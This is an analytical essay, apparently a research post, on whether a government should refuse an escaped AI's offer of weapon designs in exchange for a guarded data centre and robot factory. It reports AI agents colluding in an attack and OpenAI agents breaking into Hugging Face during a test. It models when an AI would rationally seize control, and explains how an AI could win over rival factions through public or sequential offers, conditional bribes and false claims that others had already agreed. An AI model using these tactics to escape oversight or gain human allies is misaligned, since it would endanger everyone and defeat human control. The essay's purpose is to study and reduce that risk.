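Given all this, a low estimate of *a* is fairly reasonable for the coming year but much harder to defend for the next twenty years, the period used in the formula. Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of task AI agents can complete alone had doubled every seven months on average since 2019. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, citing newer figures from METR, puts the doubling time at about four months. Neither trend shows when an AI could run a factory, but A's leaders would be unwise to assume today's limits will last two decades.

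### What one more ally changes

An AI that could take over would also have to choose to try. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out when that choice would be rational. The AI has to be able to make plans and stick to them, and it has to care about what happens in the world over a long enough period for a takeover to succeed and be useful. It would then compare its best plan for taking over with its best alternative.

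Carlsmith lists five factors in that comparison. A's help could push each of them either way.

| Factor | How A's help could favour a takeover | How it could count against one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | Guarded computers and robots make the plan more likely to work | More people know about the AI and could turn on it |
| Value of winning | The AI can take over without wrecking the industry it wants to use | It may have to share power with A |
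| Dislike of the steps required | A's soldiers do things that the AI is averse to doing | It may be averse to betraying A |
| Dislike of failing | A might shelter it after a failed attempt | It could lose A's protection |
| Value of the best alternative | A's war takes up computers that the AI wants for itself | A's protection makes life without a takeover safer |

Carlsmith's point about sharing concerns AIs that have to cooperate with other AIs whose values differ from their own. It applies to a human ally only if the AI expects to keep its side of the bargain.

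The last row has a slightly uncomfortable implication for anyone who favours refusing. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns the same reward in each period until humans shut it down. It can accept a one-off loss to seize control, after which no one can stop it.

Suppose that the AI values each period 99% as much as the one before, and that it has a 1% chance of being shut down in each period. Staying under human control is then worth about 50 periods of reward, while seizing control is worth 99 minus whatever the AI loses by doing so. The AI should therefore seize control if it would lose less than about 49 periods of reward. If A's protection cut the chance of shutdown to 0.1%, staying under human control would be worth about 91, and the AI should seize control only if it would lose less than about 8.

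So an ally can reduce an AI's reason to take over, and a refusal can leave it desperate enough to raise a.

A's leaders should not rely on this, though, because Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds and that the AI gains nothing from it except safety. An AI with hostile aims probably wants more than to be left alone. A's help would also make it easier for the AI to seize control, and an AI that no one can shut down is harder to stop if it turns on its hosts.

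How much A's help matters depends on how hard a takeover is. Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk assumes an AI so powerful that it could take over easily and in many ways. A's help would hardly change such an AI's chances, so the minister's second premise would be close to true. If a takeover is difficult, the AI has to weigh all five factors, and one ally could make the difference.

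In a later essay, Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible, though not obvious, that a superintelligent AI would have that kind of advantage if progress were extremely fast. Other AIs that were only somewhat weaker would already be helping people guard against it, and competitors' systems would be improving too. Carlsmith also warns that these AIs might team up against humans. The July attack gives that warning some support, because hundreds of agents that were supposed to be working separately chose to help one another.

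### Does asking for help show that the AI needs it?

A's leaders might reason that an AI able to succeed alone would not ask for help. If they are right, the offer would be evidence that a is low and that refusing would achieve a lot.

The offer is weak evidence that the AI needs this ally. An AI with a 90% chance of succeeding alone might still ask for help that raised its chance to 95%, as long as asking took little effort and was unlikely to expose it. Once an AI has weapon designs, sharing them takes very little effort.

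Suppose A's leaders have a 30% credence that the AI is self-sufficient, meaning it has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe alone, while a dependent AI has a 5% chance. They think a self-sufficient AI would ask for help half the time and a dependent one 95% of the time. After the AI asks for help, their credence that it is self-sufficient should fall to about 18%. Their estimate of a then falls from about 31% to 21%, which makes refusal about a seventh more effective than they thought.

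The effect of refusing also depends on what A's help would do for the AI. If the help would make success more likely, refusing removes that increase unless a substitute provides it. If it would only reduce the resources the AI needs, refusing makes the AI use more of them but may not make anyone safer. If it would make success faster, the answer depends on the period A's leaders have in mind. An AI that would take twelve years alone and three with A's help needs that help to succeed within ten years, but not within twenty.

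What the AI asks for is probably more informative than the fact that it asks. This one wants a guarded data centre and a robot factory, and has not asked for money or passwords. That fits the 2026 evidence fairly well, because physical labour and protection are what an AI would find hardest to get through a computer. If it also reveals where it is running or takes a serious risk of exposure to get help, it presumably expects to gain a lot. But even if it really needs soldiers, it may be able to get them from someone other than A.

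### Cortés and the Tlaxcalans

Hernán Cortés needed help to conquer Mexico. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, used the conquest in a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, to argue that a small force with only a modest lead in technology and cunning can sometimes conquer a large region quickly.

Cortés landed in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers. Tlaxcala, a state that the Aztecs had surrounded and fought for decades, first attacked the Spanish and then joined them. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spanish out of the capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds. The survivors retreated to Tlaxcala, where some Tlaxcalan leaders wanted to change sides. Tlaxcala kept the alliance, and Tenochtitlan fell the next year. Tlaxcala was probably *pivotal* in 1520, meaning that its choice decided whether Cortés had enough support to succeed.

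The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), attributes the outcome mainly to epidemic disease, divisions among native peoples and steel weapons. He thinks expeditions like this one would very likely have failed if any one of the three had been missing. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528 without an ally like Tlaxcala, and only four survived.

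Cortés's conquest of the Aztec Empire is better evidence about r1 than about a. There is little reason to think he could have succeeded without the Tlaxcalans.

The parallel with AI is weak in several places. The Aztecs could kill Cortés's men, who could not be copied, but an AI running in many countries could survive a defeat like the one in 1520 without sheltering in one particular state. On the other hand, the Spanish could hold a street themselves, while an AI would need people or robots to do it. Smallpox also killed huge numbers of Aztecs during the war. Cortés had not planned this advantage, and an AI might not have one like it.

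Cortés also had Spain's backing. Ships kept arriving with more men, horses and gunpowder, including a force the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him. If the Tlaxcalans had killed the survivors in 1520, they would have ended that expedition, but another would probably have followed. An escaped AI might have no such backing, or the company it escaped from might already be training its successor.

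## Why might every faction accept an offer that harms them all?

An AI that needs human help can make its offer to several factions at once, and each acceptance may make refusing worse for the others. If C gets the AI's weapon designs, for example, A faces a second dangerous neighbour. Economists call a deal's harm or benefit to people outside it an *externality*. Their models explain how every faction can accept an offer even though all would be better off if all refused.

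*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) presents a general model in which one party, the *principal*, offers a contract to each of several *agents*, and each agent's payoff can depend on everybody's contracts. The model covers cases including company takeovers and the sale of a nuclear weapon to one of several rival nations. In the basic version, the principal commits to public offers and the agents respond simultaneously. Each agent accepts if, given that all the others accept, it does at least as well by accepting as by refusing. The worse it is to be the only one who refuses, the less the principal has to pay. If each acceptance hurts those who refuse, the principal tends to sign more contracts than would be best for the principal and agents combined.

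### A game with three factions

Suppose the AI makes its offer to A, C and a fourth state, D. It can succeed only if at least two of them accept, and its success would be a catastrophe. The numbers that follow are invented and measure how much each government cares about a result. A faction that accepts gets help worth 2. A faction that refuses while another accepts loses 3, because it falls behind. If the AI succeeds, everyone loses 10, including any faction that refused.

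| Other factions that accept | Payoff from accepting | Payoff from refusing | Gain from accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| One | 2 − 10 = −8 | −3 | −5 |
| Both | 2 − 10 = −8 | −10 − 3 = −13 | +5 |

A faction gains by accepting unless exactly one other faction accepts. In that case it is pivotal, as Tlaxcala probably was for Cortés.

An outcome is stable if no faction would gain by changing its answer while the others kept theirs. Universal refusal is not stable, because any faction could gain 2 by becoming the only ally. An outcome with two allies is also unstable, because either ally could improve from −8 to −3 by pulling out, and the faction left outside could improve from −13 to −8 by joining.

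That leaves two kinds of stable outcome. If only one faction accepts, it gains 2, the other two lose 3 each, and the AI fails. If all three accept, the AI succeeds and each faction loses 8.

The three allies would all prefer universal refusal, which would give them 0 each, but none can bring it about alone. A faction that pulled out would drop to −13, since the other two are enough for the AI. Even if the AI stopped helping and demanded something worth up to 3 from each ally, none would gain by leaving.

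### What the factions know about one another

Suppose the AI asks A first, then C, then D, and each answer is public and final. D will accept if both of the others have accepted or if neither has, and will refuse if exactly one has.

C can predict this. If A has accepted and C accepts too, D will also accept, and C will end up with −8. If C refuses, D becomes pivotal and also refuses, so C loses only 3 and is better off refusing. A can predict this too, so it accepts and gets 2. The AI ends up with one ally and fails.

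If A refused, C would take its place as the only ally and D would stay out. The minister in A who said that C would accept is therefore right, and q is 100%. But one ally is not enough to cause a catastrophe, so there is none whether A accepts or refuses.

Now suppose the factions answer secretly or at the same moment. A has to guess what the others will do. If A thinks that C and D will each accept with probability p, independently of each other, its expected gain from accepting is

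2 × (1 − p)² − 5 × 2p(1 − p) + 5 × p² = 17p² − 14p + 2

This is positive if p is below about 18% or above about 64%. If p is 50%, A should refuse, because its choice is too likely to determine whether the AI succeeds. If p is 70%, A should accept, because the AI will probably succeed anyway.

If all three governments think the others are 70% likely to accept, all three accept and the AI succeeds. They also all accept if they think the others are only 10% likely to, because each then hopes to be the only ally. A would also accept if it expected C and D to make the same choice as each other, whatever it was, since A's own choice could not then change whether the AI succeeds. The AI might encourage that expectation by letting A know that C and D were receiving identical arguments.

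*Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) describes a similar trap in a market. A monopolist asks 100 identical customers to promise not to buy from any rival. A new rival would need at least 15 customers to produce efficiently, so 86 promises are enough to keep it out. Customers lose more from monopoly prices than the monopolist gains, so compensating enough of them may cost the monopolist more than exclusion is worth. But a customer who expects everyone else to sign loses nothing by signing too. It can therefore be stable for everyone to sign or for nobody to sign.

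The offer itself can affect which of these happens. Customers know that the monopolist gains nothing unless enough of them sign, so each may take the offer as a sign that the others will. The monopolist can also set a sudden deadline that leaves customers no time to talk to each other. Similarly, A's leaders could reason that a very capable AI would not ask unless it expected enough factions to agree. They would then raise their estimate of q without having learned anything about C or D.

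Public answers protected the three factions only because the AI never improved its offer. Rasmusen and colleagues give an example in which the monopolist can raise its offer. It needs 90 of 100 customers to accept in order to keep a rival out. Each customer loses 14 by being unable to buy from the rival, and the monopolist gains 10 per customer, or 1,000 in total, if it keeps the rival out. Paying 90 customers 14 each would cost 1,260, which is more than it would gain.

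But suppose the monopolist has already signed 70 customers and needs 20 more. Those 20 would cost at most 280, and the remaining 30 customers are worth 300 to it, so it would pay if it had to. The next ten customers know this and see that refusing would not save them, so they sign for nothing. The same reasoning applies to the customers before them, so even the first 70 sign for nothing.

These customers knew what everyone before them had decided, so they were not misjudging one another. In *Contracts and Externalities*, Genicot and Ray (2003) rule out coordination failures altogether. In their model, an agent without a contract does better the more other agents remain free. If the principal can approach each agent only once, it makes good offers to some of them simultaneously, then much worse offers to the rest one at a time. The last agents accept because hardly anyone else is still free.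 If the principal can return to agents who refused, those agents can sometimes hold out for a while but always give in eventually.

If factions can see one another's answers, they can tell when they are pivotal. But letting them see the offers can help the AI, which can use a generous offer to A to convince C that A will accept. Segal finds that private offers can do less harm than public ones for exclusive contracts like the monopolist's. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide-and-conquer tactics can work with public offers, but not with private ones if an agent who receives a surprising offer keeps the same beliefs about what the others were offered.

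### A promise that the AI never has to keep

The only reason to refuse in the three-faction game is the chance of being pivotal. The AI can remove that reason by promising a further 6 to any faction whose acceptance is pivotal. If exactly one other faction accepts, accepting now gives 2 − 10 + 6 = −2, better than the −3 from refusing. Accepting is therefore best whatever the others do.

All three factions accept, and none is pivotal any longer because the AI needs only two of them to succeed. Each ends up with −8, and none receives the 6. Answering publicly and in turn no longer helps. D will accept whatever the others answered, C knows this and accepts too, and A can see that the AI will succeed whether or not A accepts.

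The trick comes from *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004). Three neighbours vote on whether to sell their shared green space to a developer at a terrible price. The developer promises each of them a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation if their vote is decisive. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive, and they lose the green space and get a penny each.

In the basic model, voters care about money and the result but not about how they vote. They can talk but cannot make binding agreements. The developer sees every vote, keeps all promises and can make each payment depend on how everyone voted. Under these assumptions, the trick works with any number of voters and any majority rule short of unanimity. According to the 2007 version of *Bribing Voters*, a key condition is that the developer can reward decisive votes differently. If payment can depend only on a voter's own vote,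 the developer has to compensate two of the three neighbours in full.

If the AI could not make conditional promises, it would also have to give more. It could offer A and C an extra 6 each for accepting, whatever the others did. A would accept, C would accept knowing that A would, and D would then accept for the ordinary 2. The AI would give 12 on top of its ordinary help. Chan shows in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* that, in a large class of models, winning agents over in sequence like this is the principal's best option if it cannot count on them settling on the outcome it prefers.

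The trick also depends on the AI asking more factions than it needs. If it needed all three, each would be pivotal, and the AI would owe them 18 in total.

Even ordinary bribes can be cheap when people doubt that their own choice matters. *Buying voters* (2024) includes an example with three committee members whose losses from a proposal range from 0 to 1. With a bribe of just over 0.30 each, the only stable outcome is that they all accept, including a member who would lose 1. With smaller bribes, everyone accepting is still one of several stable outcomes.

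*Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* cites testimony suggesting that when Jimmy Hoffa, the American union leader, tried to bribe jurors in the 1960s, he tried to convince them that he had already bought the jury. An AI could likewise tell A that C and D had signed, and A might have no way to check.

### How the replacement argument can make itself true

The earlier calculation assumed that A's intelligence service could estimate q by studying C, but q also depends on what C believes about A and D. Suppose a minister in each of the three capitals persuades the government to accept by arguing that the others will accept anyway. All three governments then accept, partly because their ministers predicted that the others would.

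A's spies might find real evidence that C is preparing to accept. But C may be preparing only because it expects A to accept. To estimate q, the chance that C accepts after A has refused, A would need to know how C would respond to a refusal.

A refusal can reverse the others' choice if they learn of it before deciding. Suppose there is no promise of 6, and A has answered publicly while C and D are undecided. If A has accepted, C does better by accepting if it thinks D is more than 50% likely to accept. If A has refused, C does better by accepting only if it thinks D is less than about 29% likely to accept. So expecting D to accept gives C a reason to accept if A has accepted, but a reason to refuse if A has refused.

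After A publicly refuses, there are two kinds of stable result. In one, either C or D becomes the AI's only ally, so another faction is certain to replace A, but the AI still fails. In the other, C and D cannot settle which of them will accept, and each accepts with a probability of two in seven. At least one then accepts 49% of the time, but both accept only 8% of the time. When an AI needs several allies, A's leaders should therefore estimate the chance that enough factions accept, which can be far lower than the chance that at least one does.

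A secret refusal does not have this effect. If C and D are both going to accept and never learn that A refused, the AI still succeeds and A is worse off for refusing. If the AI has promised 6 to pivotal factions, even a public refusal fails, because C and D both still accept.

The more factions the AI approaches, the less likely each is to be pivotal. If C and D are each 70% likely to accept, A is pivotal 42% of the time. If the AI approached 21 factions and needed 11, and the others were each 70% likely to accept, A would be pivotal only about 3% of the time. Segal proves more generally that if each agent has a small chance of failing to respond, and that chance does not shrink too fast as the number of agents grows, each agent's effect on the outcome becomes negligible. In the AI Futures story, Agent-4 writes to several dozen leaders, which would give each an excuse to think their own answer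 hardly mattered.

### What the models leave out

The promise of 6 is probably the least realistic part of the game. The AI owes the money only after it has succeeded, when nobody could force it to pay. Dal Bó suggests that a company might honour its promises because it expects to bribe later committees, but an AI that had taken permanent control would have no such reason. A faction whose choice would decide the outcome would prefer to accept only if it thought the AI was more than 83% likely to pay. The AI could promise more to make up for the doubt, but leaders who distrust a promise of 6 may also distrust a larger one.

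However, in a 2003 version of *Bribing Voters*, Dal Bó finds that a briber may be able to pay less if voters suspect that it has large resources. Leaders could easily suspect that a highly capable AI does. The ordinary help is also easier to believe in than the bonus, since A could test a weapon design before handing over a data centre. Distrust therefore weakens the trick, but all three may still accept because they expect one another to.

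The factions might also talk to each other. Rasmusen and colleagues think exclusion is unlikely if buyers can communicate easily, because they would all prefer that nobody signed. Landeo and Spier (2009) found some support for this in *Naked Exclusion*, a laboratory experiment based partly on the earlier paper of that name. When the seller had to make every buyer the same offer, communication made exclusion less likely. But when buyers could communicate, exclusion was more likely if the seller could offer them different terms, and sellers turned to divide-and-conquer offers.

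A, C and D would have a harder time than those customers. None of them wants all three to become the AI's allies, but each is better off by 5 as the only ally than when another faction is the only ally, so they might spend the meeting arguing about who gets to accept. If the AI has believably promised 6, even a friendly meeting does not help, because each faction still gains by breaking an agreement to refuse.

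If the other factions could impose a penalty of more than 5 on any faction that accepted, refusing would be best in every row of the table, even with the bonus. A leader's conscience might have a similar effect. Dal Bó finds that free bribery stops working when voters suffer for voting the wrong way, whatever the result of the vote. But the AI could offer more, and real factions might not be able to organise such a punishment.

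A more worrying omission is uncertainty. The factions know that the AI's success would be a catastrophe, whereas A only suspects it. Suppose each faction thinks there is a 40% chance that the AI is hostile, and that its success would be harmless if it isn't. The expected loss from its success is then 4 instead of 10, so even a pivotal faction gains 1 by accepting. All three accept without any secrecy or special promises, and each has an expected payoff of −2, compared with 0 if all had refused. With these payoffs, the same thing happens whenever they put the chance of hostility between 20% and 50%.

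## How often is a party that refuses replaced by another?

In the three-faction game, every faction could use the AI's help, and the AI would work with any of them. A's minister makes the same assumptions about C. But for C to replace A, four things have to happen:

1. C hears about the offer while it is still open.
2. C has what the AI needs, such as a data centre that it can guard.
3. C's leaders want the deal.
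4. The AI is willing to work with C.

Suppose each step has an 80% chance of happening, given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all four is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so C is somewhat more likely to stay out than to accept, even though each step is likely. If each step has a 90% chance, the chance of all four is only about 66%.

This could change A's decision. In the earlier example where only one side could have the AI, refusing raised the total risk by 3.6 percentage points when q was 80%. If q is 41%, refusing lowers the risk by 6.9 points. Refusing lowers the risk whenever q is below two thirds.

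Splitting a prediction into steps can also make it look too unlikely, because people tend to judge each step without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. An AI looking for a host would mostly approach governments that had a suitable data centre and that it was willing to work with. If C is one of them, it will almost certainly hear about the offer. The probabilities that C hears about the offer and that the AI finds C acceptable might therefore be 95% each, which raises the overall probability to about 58%.

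Other candidates would raise q, but none of them would hear about the offer if B caught the AI before it could contact anyone else. If nothing else could keep them from hearing about it, three candidates with a 41% chance each would bring q to 71%, compared with 79% if their chances were independent. Adding more candidates could not raise q above 80%.

Nobody has data on how often one faction replaces another as the ally of a hostile AI. In this deal A would supply computers and protection, so the closest evidence comes from cases where suppliers turned a customer away.

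### Arms sales after a supplier withdraws

Governments often defend arms exports by saying that if they don't sell the weapons, someone else will. The Stimson Center, a US research organisation, checked this claim in *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) by looking at what Pakistan and Turkey did when the United States restricted sales to them.

When the US suspended arms supplies, Pakistan's purchases from China jumped. During the Cold War, though, China mostly had small arms and other less advanced equipment to sell. The Soviet Union made weapons as sophisticated as the American ones, but Pakistan bought hardly any because changing sides in the Cold War was difficult. China now offers much better equipment, but Pakistan has still made some concessions to Washington to keep its American F-16 fighters flying.

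When Turkey could not buy from the US, it bought overwhelmingly from other NATO members, though they often restricted sales at the same time as the US. Turkey did buy a Russian air defence system, and the US responded by removing Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme. As of 2023, Turkey was still asking for F-16s and had not switched the Russian system on. An American embargo in the 1970s also pushed Turkey to build its own arms industry, and the share of its equipment that came from abroad eventually fell from 70% to 30%. An AI might similarly build what A had refused to provide, but that possibility is part of *a*, the chance that the AI succeeds without an ally.

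In both countries, someone else did sell, but often not the same thing. These two cases were picked to illustrate an argument, and the Stimson Center itself calls for large quantitative studies of what customers do after a cut.

It also lists what makes switching hard, including a lack of other producers or money, and the cost of new spare parts and training. Some of these obstacles would hardly slow an AI down, since software can move to C's computers without any retraining. But rifles are much easier to replace than advanced fighters, which few countries can make. If an AI wanted only computing power, replacing its supplier would be more like replacing a supplier of rifles. This one also wants a robot factory and an army to guard its data centre, which far fewer states could provide.

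### What US export law accepts as proof

US law has a formal test for the claim that someone else would supply a product. If the government refuses an export licence on national security grounds, the exporter can argue that the buyer could get an equivalent abroad, a condition the law calls *foreign availability*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* (Part 768 of the US export regulations) sets four requirements for this claim, which A's minister could also be asked to meet.

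| Requirement | Meaning in the regulation | What A's minister would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Available in fact | The buyer's country makes the item or can get it from a third country | C would really host the AI |
| Non-US source | The other supplier is outside US jurisdiction | A has no authority to stop C |
| Sufficient quantity | There is enough to make the US restriction ineffective | C can provide enough for the AI to cause a catastrophe |
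| Comparable quality | The item is alike in function, technical approach, performance, maintainability and service life | C's help would be about as useful to the AI as A's |

The exporter must supply evidence, such as the other supplier's production figures, catalogues, photographs or eyewitness statements. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 768*, no single item of this kind is usually enough to meet a requirement. A minister's unsupported claim that C would obviously accept would not meet this standard.

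Part 768 also deals with the problem that each contribution can look small. An exporter who proves foreign availability can get a licence only for the items, countries and quantities in the claim. The government will refuse the licence if granting it would itself defeat the purpose of the restriction, and it does not intend the procedure to let a country collect a sufficient quantity bit by bit.

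Even when all four requirements are met, the president can keep the restriction for reasons of national security. The president must then try to end the foreign supply by negotiating with the governments behind it. For A, the equivalent would be talking to C.

The test is a useful standard of proof, but it does not show how often such claims are true. It also works better for goods than for alliances. A company's catalogue is decent evidence that it wants to sell machine tools, but C's leaders would be very unlikely to advertise that they were open to offers from an escaped AI.

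### How the Pentagon replaced Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic refused terms that the US military wanted, and the military found other suppliers. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised these concerns, and set a deadline of 27 February.

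Hegseth was right that there were others. The AI company xAI had agreed the day before to let the military use its Grok models in classified systems for all lawful uses. Anthropic held to its refusal, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth directed the department to designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*).

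OpenAI says its agreement differs from the one Anthropic turned down. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allows all lawful purposes but bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. An amendment announced on 2 March rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software on them and keeps security-cleared staff involved. It maintains that this arrangement offers better protection than Anthropic's original contract did. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo.

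What Anthropic's refusal achieved depends on who is right about the safeguards. If the safeguards work, the military ended up with a supplier whose limits are easier to enforce, since Anthropic's own limits were purely contractual. If the safeguards don't work, the refusal kept Anthropic out of uses it objected to without preventing them. The fact that a substitute stepped in settles q but leaves r2 open.

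The department found a willing substitute for Claude in hours but took about seven months to replace it. On 1 May, DefenseScoop (2026) reported that eight companies had signed agreements to put AI on the department's classified networks. OpenAI's product for unclassified work arrived only on 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). In September, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's tools (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department had stopped using those tools by early October (BBC report in Prensa Libre, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*).

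Michael also said that relying on one model had been a mistake, regardless of who was right in the dispute. A party that has been refused once may line up several partners and end up with more than it had before. An AI that A had turned down might do the same.

The lawsuits continue. In August the district court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, but said the department was free to choose its suppliers. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under a different law, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

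Anthropic was in A's position here, and the Pentagon, which was looking for a replacement, was in the AI's. The Pentagon is a lawful customer with an enormous budget, and several companies already sold similar models and could work with it openly, so q was bound to be close to 100%. An escaped AI would have fewer parties to turn to. A refusal can also fail without any substitute if the other side can take what it wants. Hegseth, for example, had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without its restrictions.

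### Would suspicion put a substitute off?

C's leaders would presumably have heard the same warnings about the AI as A's leaders, which might stop them from accepting its help. The little evidence on whether customers abandon AI systems after misconduct isn't encouraging. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The Pentagon added OpenAI's product to its approved tools at the end of August, and in September Michael told reporters that military users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Anthropic's models.

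Still, the approval had been under way for months, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, so they were not what the military was buying. A customer could also see the attack as a mistake that OpenAI would fix, whereas C would have no company to complain to.

In the Anthropic dispute, the customer that dropped the AI distrusted the company rather than the model. A department memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no way to do this once the model was deployed, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

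Michael wrote the memo on 2 March. Two days later, after the formal designation was signed, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos. If officials feared sabotage, they still wanted a useful system. The court thought they did not fear it, and if that is right, the episode is weak evidence about whether suspicion deters anyone.

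### Two acts of restraint in biology

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The programme continued even after anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people nearby.

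The Soviet programme dated from the 1920s, so it did not begin because the Americans had stopped, although people sometimes cite this case as proof that restraint only lets someone worse take over. Ken Alibek, a senior figure in the programme who later moved to the US, recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe the Americans had stopped. If he is right, the Soviets would probably have expanded their work whatever Nixon did. That makes the Soviet Union a rival that was going ahead anyway, as in the earlier cases where both A and C could have the AI. American restraint still removed the danger of an accident or theft in the American programme.

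Scientists had more success with a pause on some early genetic engineering. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, that the experiments might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Laboratories widely observed the pause, though no law required them to. It lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where scientists agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules.

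Several things made this pause easier to keep. It covered a narrow set of experiments and lasted only about seven months. Few laboratories had the technique, and their scientists mostly knew one another. They also wanted to publish, which would have revealed any forbidden experiment. A weapon can be useful while it stays secret, and the 1972 treaty had no inspections that might have exposed one. Falling behind a military rival also seems much worse than publishing a few months late.

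Fear of a shared danger probably helped too, because an escaped microbe would have infected the people in the laboratory first. But Soviet officials had the same reason to be afraid, and they continued their biological weapons program even after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. Such a danger does not reliably deter a government that thinks its rival is still developing the same weapons.

A's case is much closer to biological weapons than to the DNA pause. C has an enemy, could keep the deal secret, and might not believe that A had refused. C could also accept partly because it expects A to accept, as the three-faction game showed.

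### What A's leaders could conclude about q

The share of these refusals that ended in replacement would not be a useful estimate of q, because there are only a handful of cases and they are not a random sample. People remember a refusal when somebody else steps in and makes it look pointless. If the customer gives up after being turned away, there may be no story to report.

Parties that are easy to replace may find it easier to refuse. A supplier that no one else can match is likely to face more pressure to give in, so it may never appear among the refusals. This would make replacement look more common than it would be for a typical party. Secrecy can hide replacements and make them look less common. While American and European scientists were observing the pause on recombinant DNA, the Soviet Union was organising a secret effort to use genetic engineering in weapons. A substitute that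 hides its deal with an AI would likewise make a refusal look more successful than it was.

The AI also chooses whom to ask. If it approached A first because A suited it best, the next candidate probably has less to give or more reason to say no. If it approached A only after others had turned it down, q may be quite low, and A's answer could matter a great deal. A's intelligence service should therefore try to find out who else the AI has approached and how they answered.

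These cases don't justify setting q at 100% just because C could gain from the deal. If several states have guarded data centres and a quarrel with B, the range of 50% to 90% used earlier seems reasonable. If C is the only such state, q should probably be lower, and most of the uncertainty is about whether C's leaders would want the deal. The historical cases help least with that question, because none of the substitutes thought their new partner might be an enemy of everyone.

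## What does refusal gain if it only buys time or prompts others to refuse?

Suppose C does take A's place, but needs six months to hear about the offer, argue about it in cabinet and prepare a site. The formula for the effect of refusing leaves out this delay. It also treats C's chance of accepting as fixed, although A's refusal might lower it.

### What six months could be worth

A delay lowers the total risk only if something protective happens in the time gained. B's engineers might find and delete the AI's copies, researchers might work out how to tell whether it is hostile, or the war might end and remove C's reason for accepting. If nothing like that happens, the six extra months are still worth having, but the chance of catastrophe is unchanged.

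Suppose that defences arrive at a constant rate of 0.3 a year. The chance that at least one arrives within t years is then

1 − e^(−0.3t)

where e is about 2.718. Six months give a chance of about 14%, one year 26% and two years 45%.

In the first example, refusing lowered the risk by only 2 percentage points when C was certain to accept. Now suppose that C accepts six months later, and that a defence arriving before then would make C's alliance harmless. The risk after refusal falls from 28% to about 25%, so refusing now lowers the risk by about 5 points, most of which come from the delay.

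The rate of 0.3 is invented, and holding it constant is a strong assumption. If only A knows what the AI is asking for, hardly anyone will be working on a defence against it.

Waiting has its own dangers. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* describes a heart patient who could have a risky operation now or live with a small daily risk that adds up. Whether the patient should wait depends partly on whether a more skillful surgeon is likely to become available. While A waits for its equivalent of a better surgeon, the AI can look for ways to manage without an ally, and C can build a bigger data centre. With the numbers above, refusing would be worse than accepting if the six months raised r2, the danger of C's alliance, from 24% to more than about 31%.

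### How much time AI companies could buy

Nobody has estimated how long a refusal like A's would delay a hostile AI. The closest figures are for AI companies that slow themselves down. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law requiring AI companies to wait 60 to 90 days.

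*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model put the effect of the six-week pretraining delay at a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

A waiting period does more because it applies to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up AI research. The resulting delays are fairly short because researchers can keep using the best model that has finished its wait, which is only slightly behind the newest one.

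The last column of this table applies the invented rate of 0.3 defences a year to each estimate.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Chance that a defence arrives in that time |
|---|---|---|
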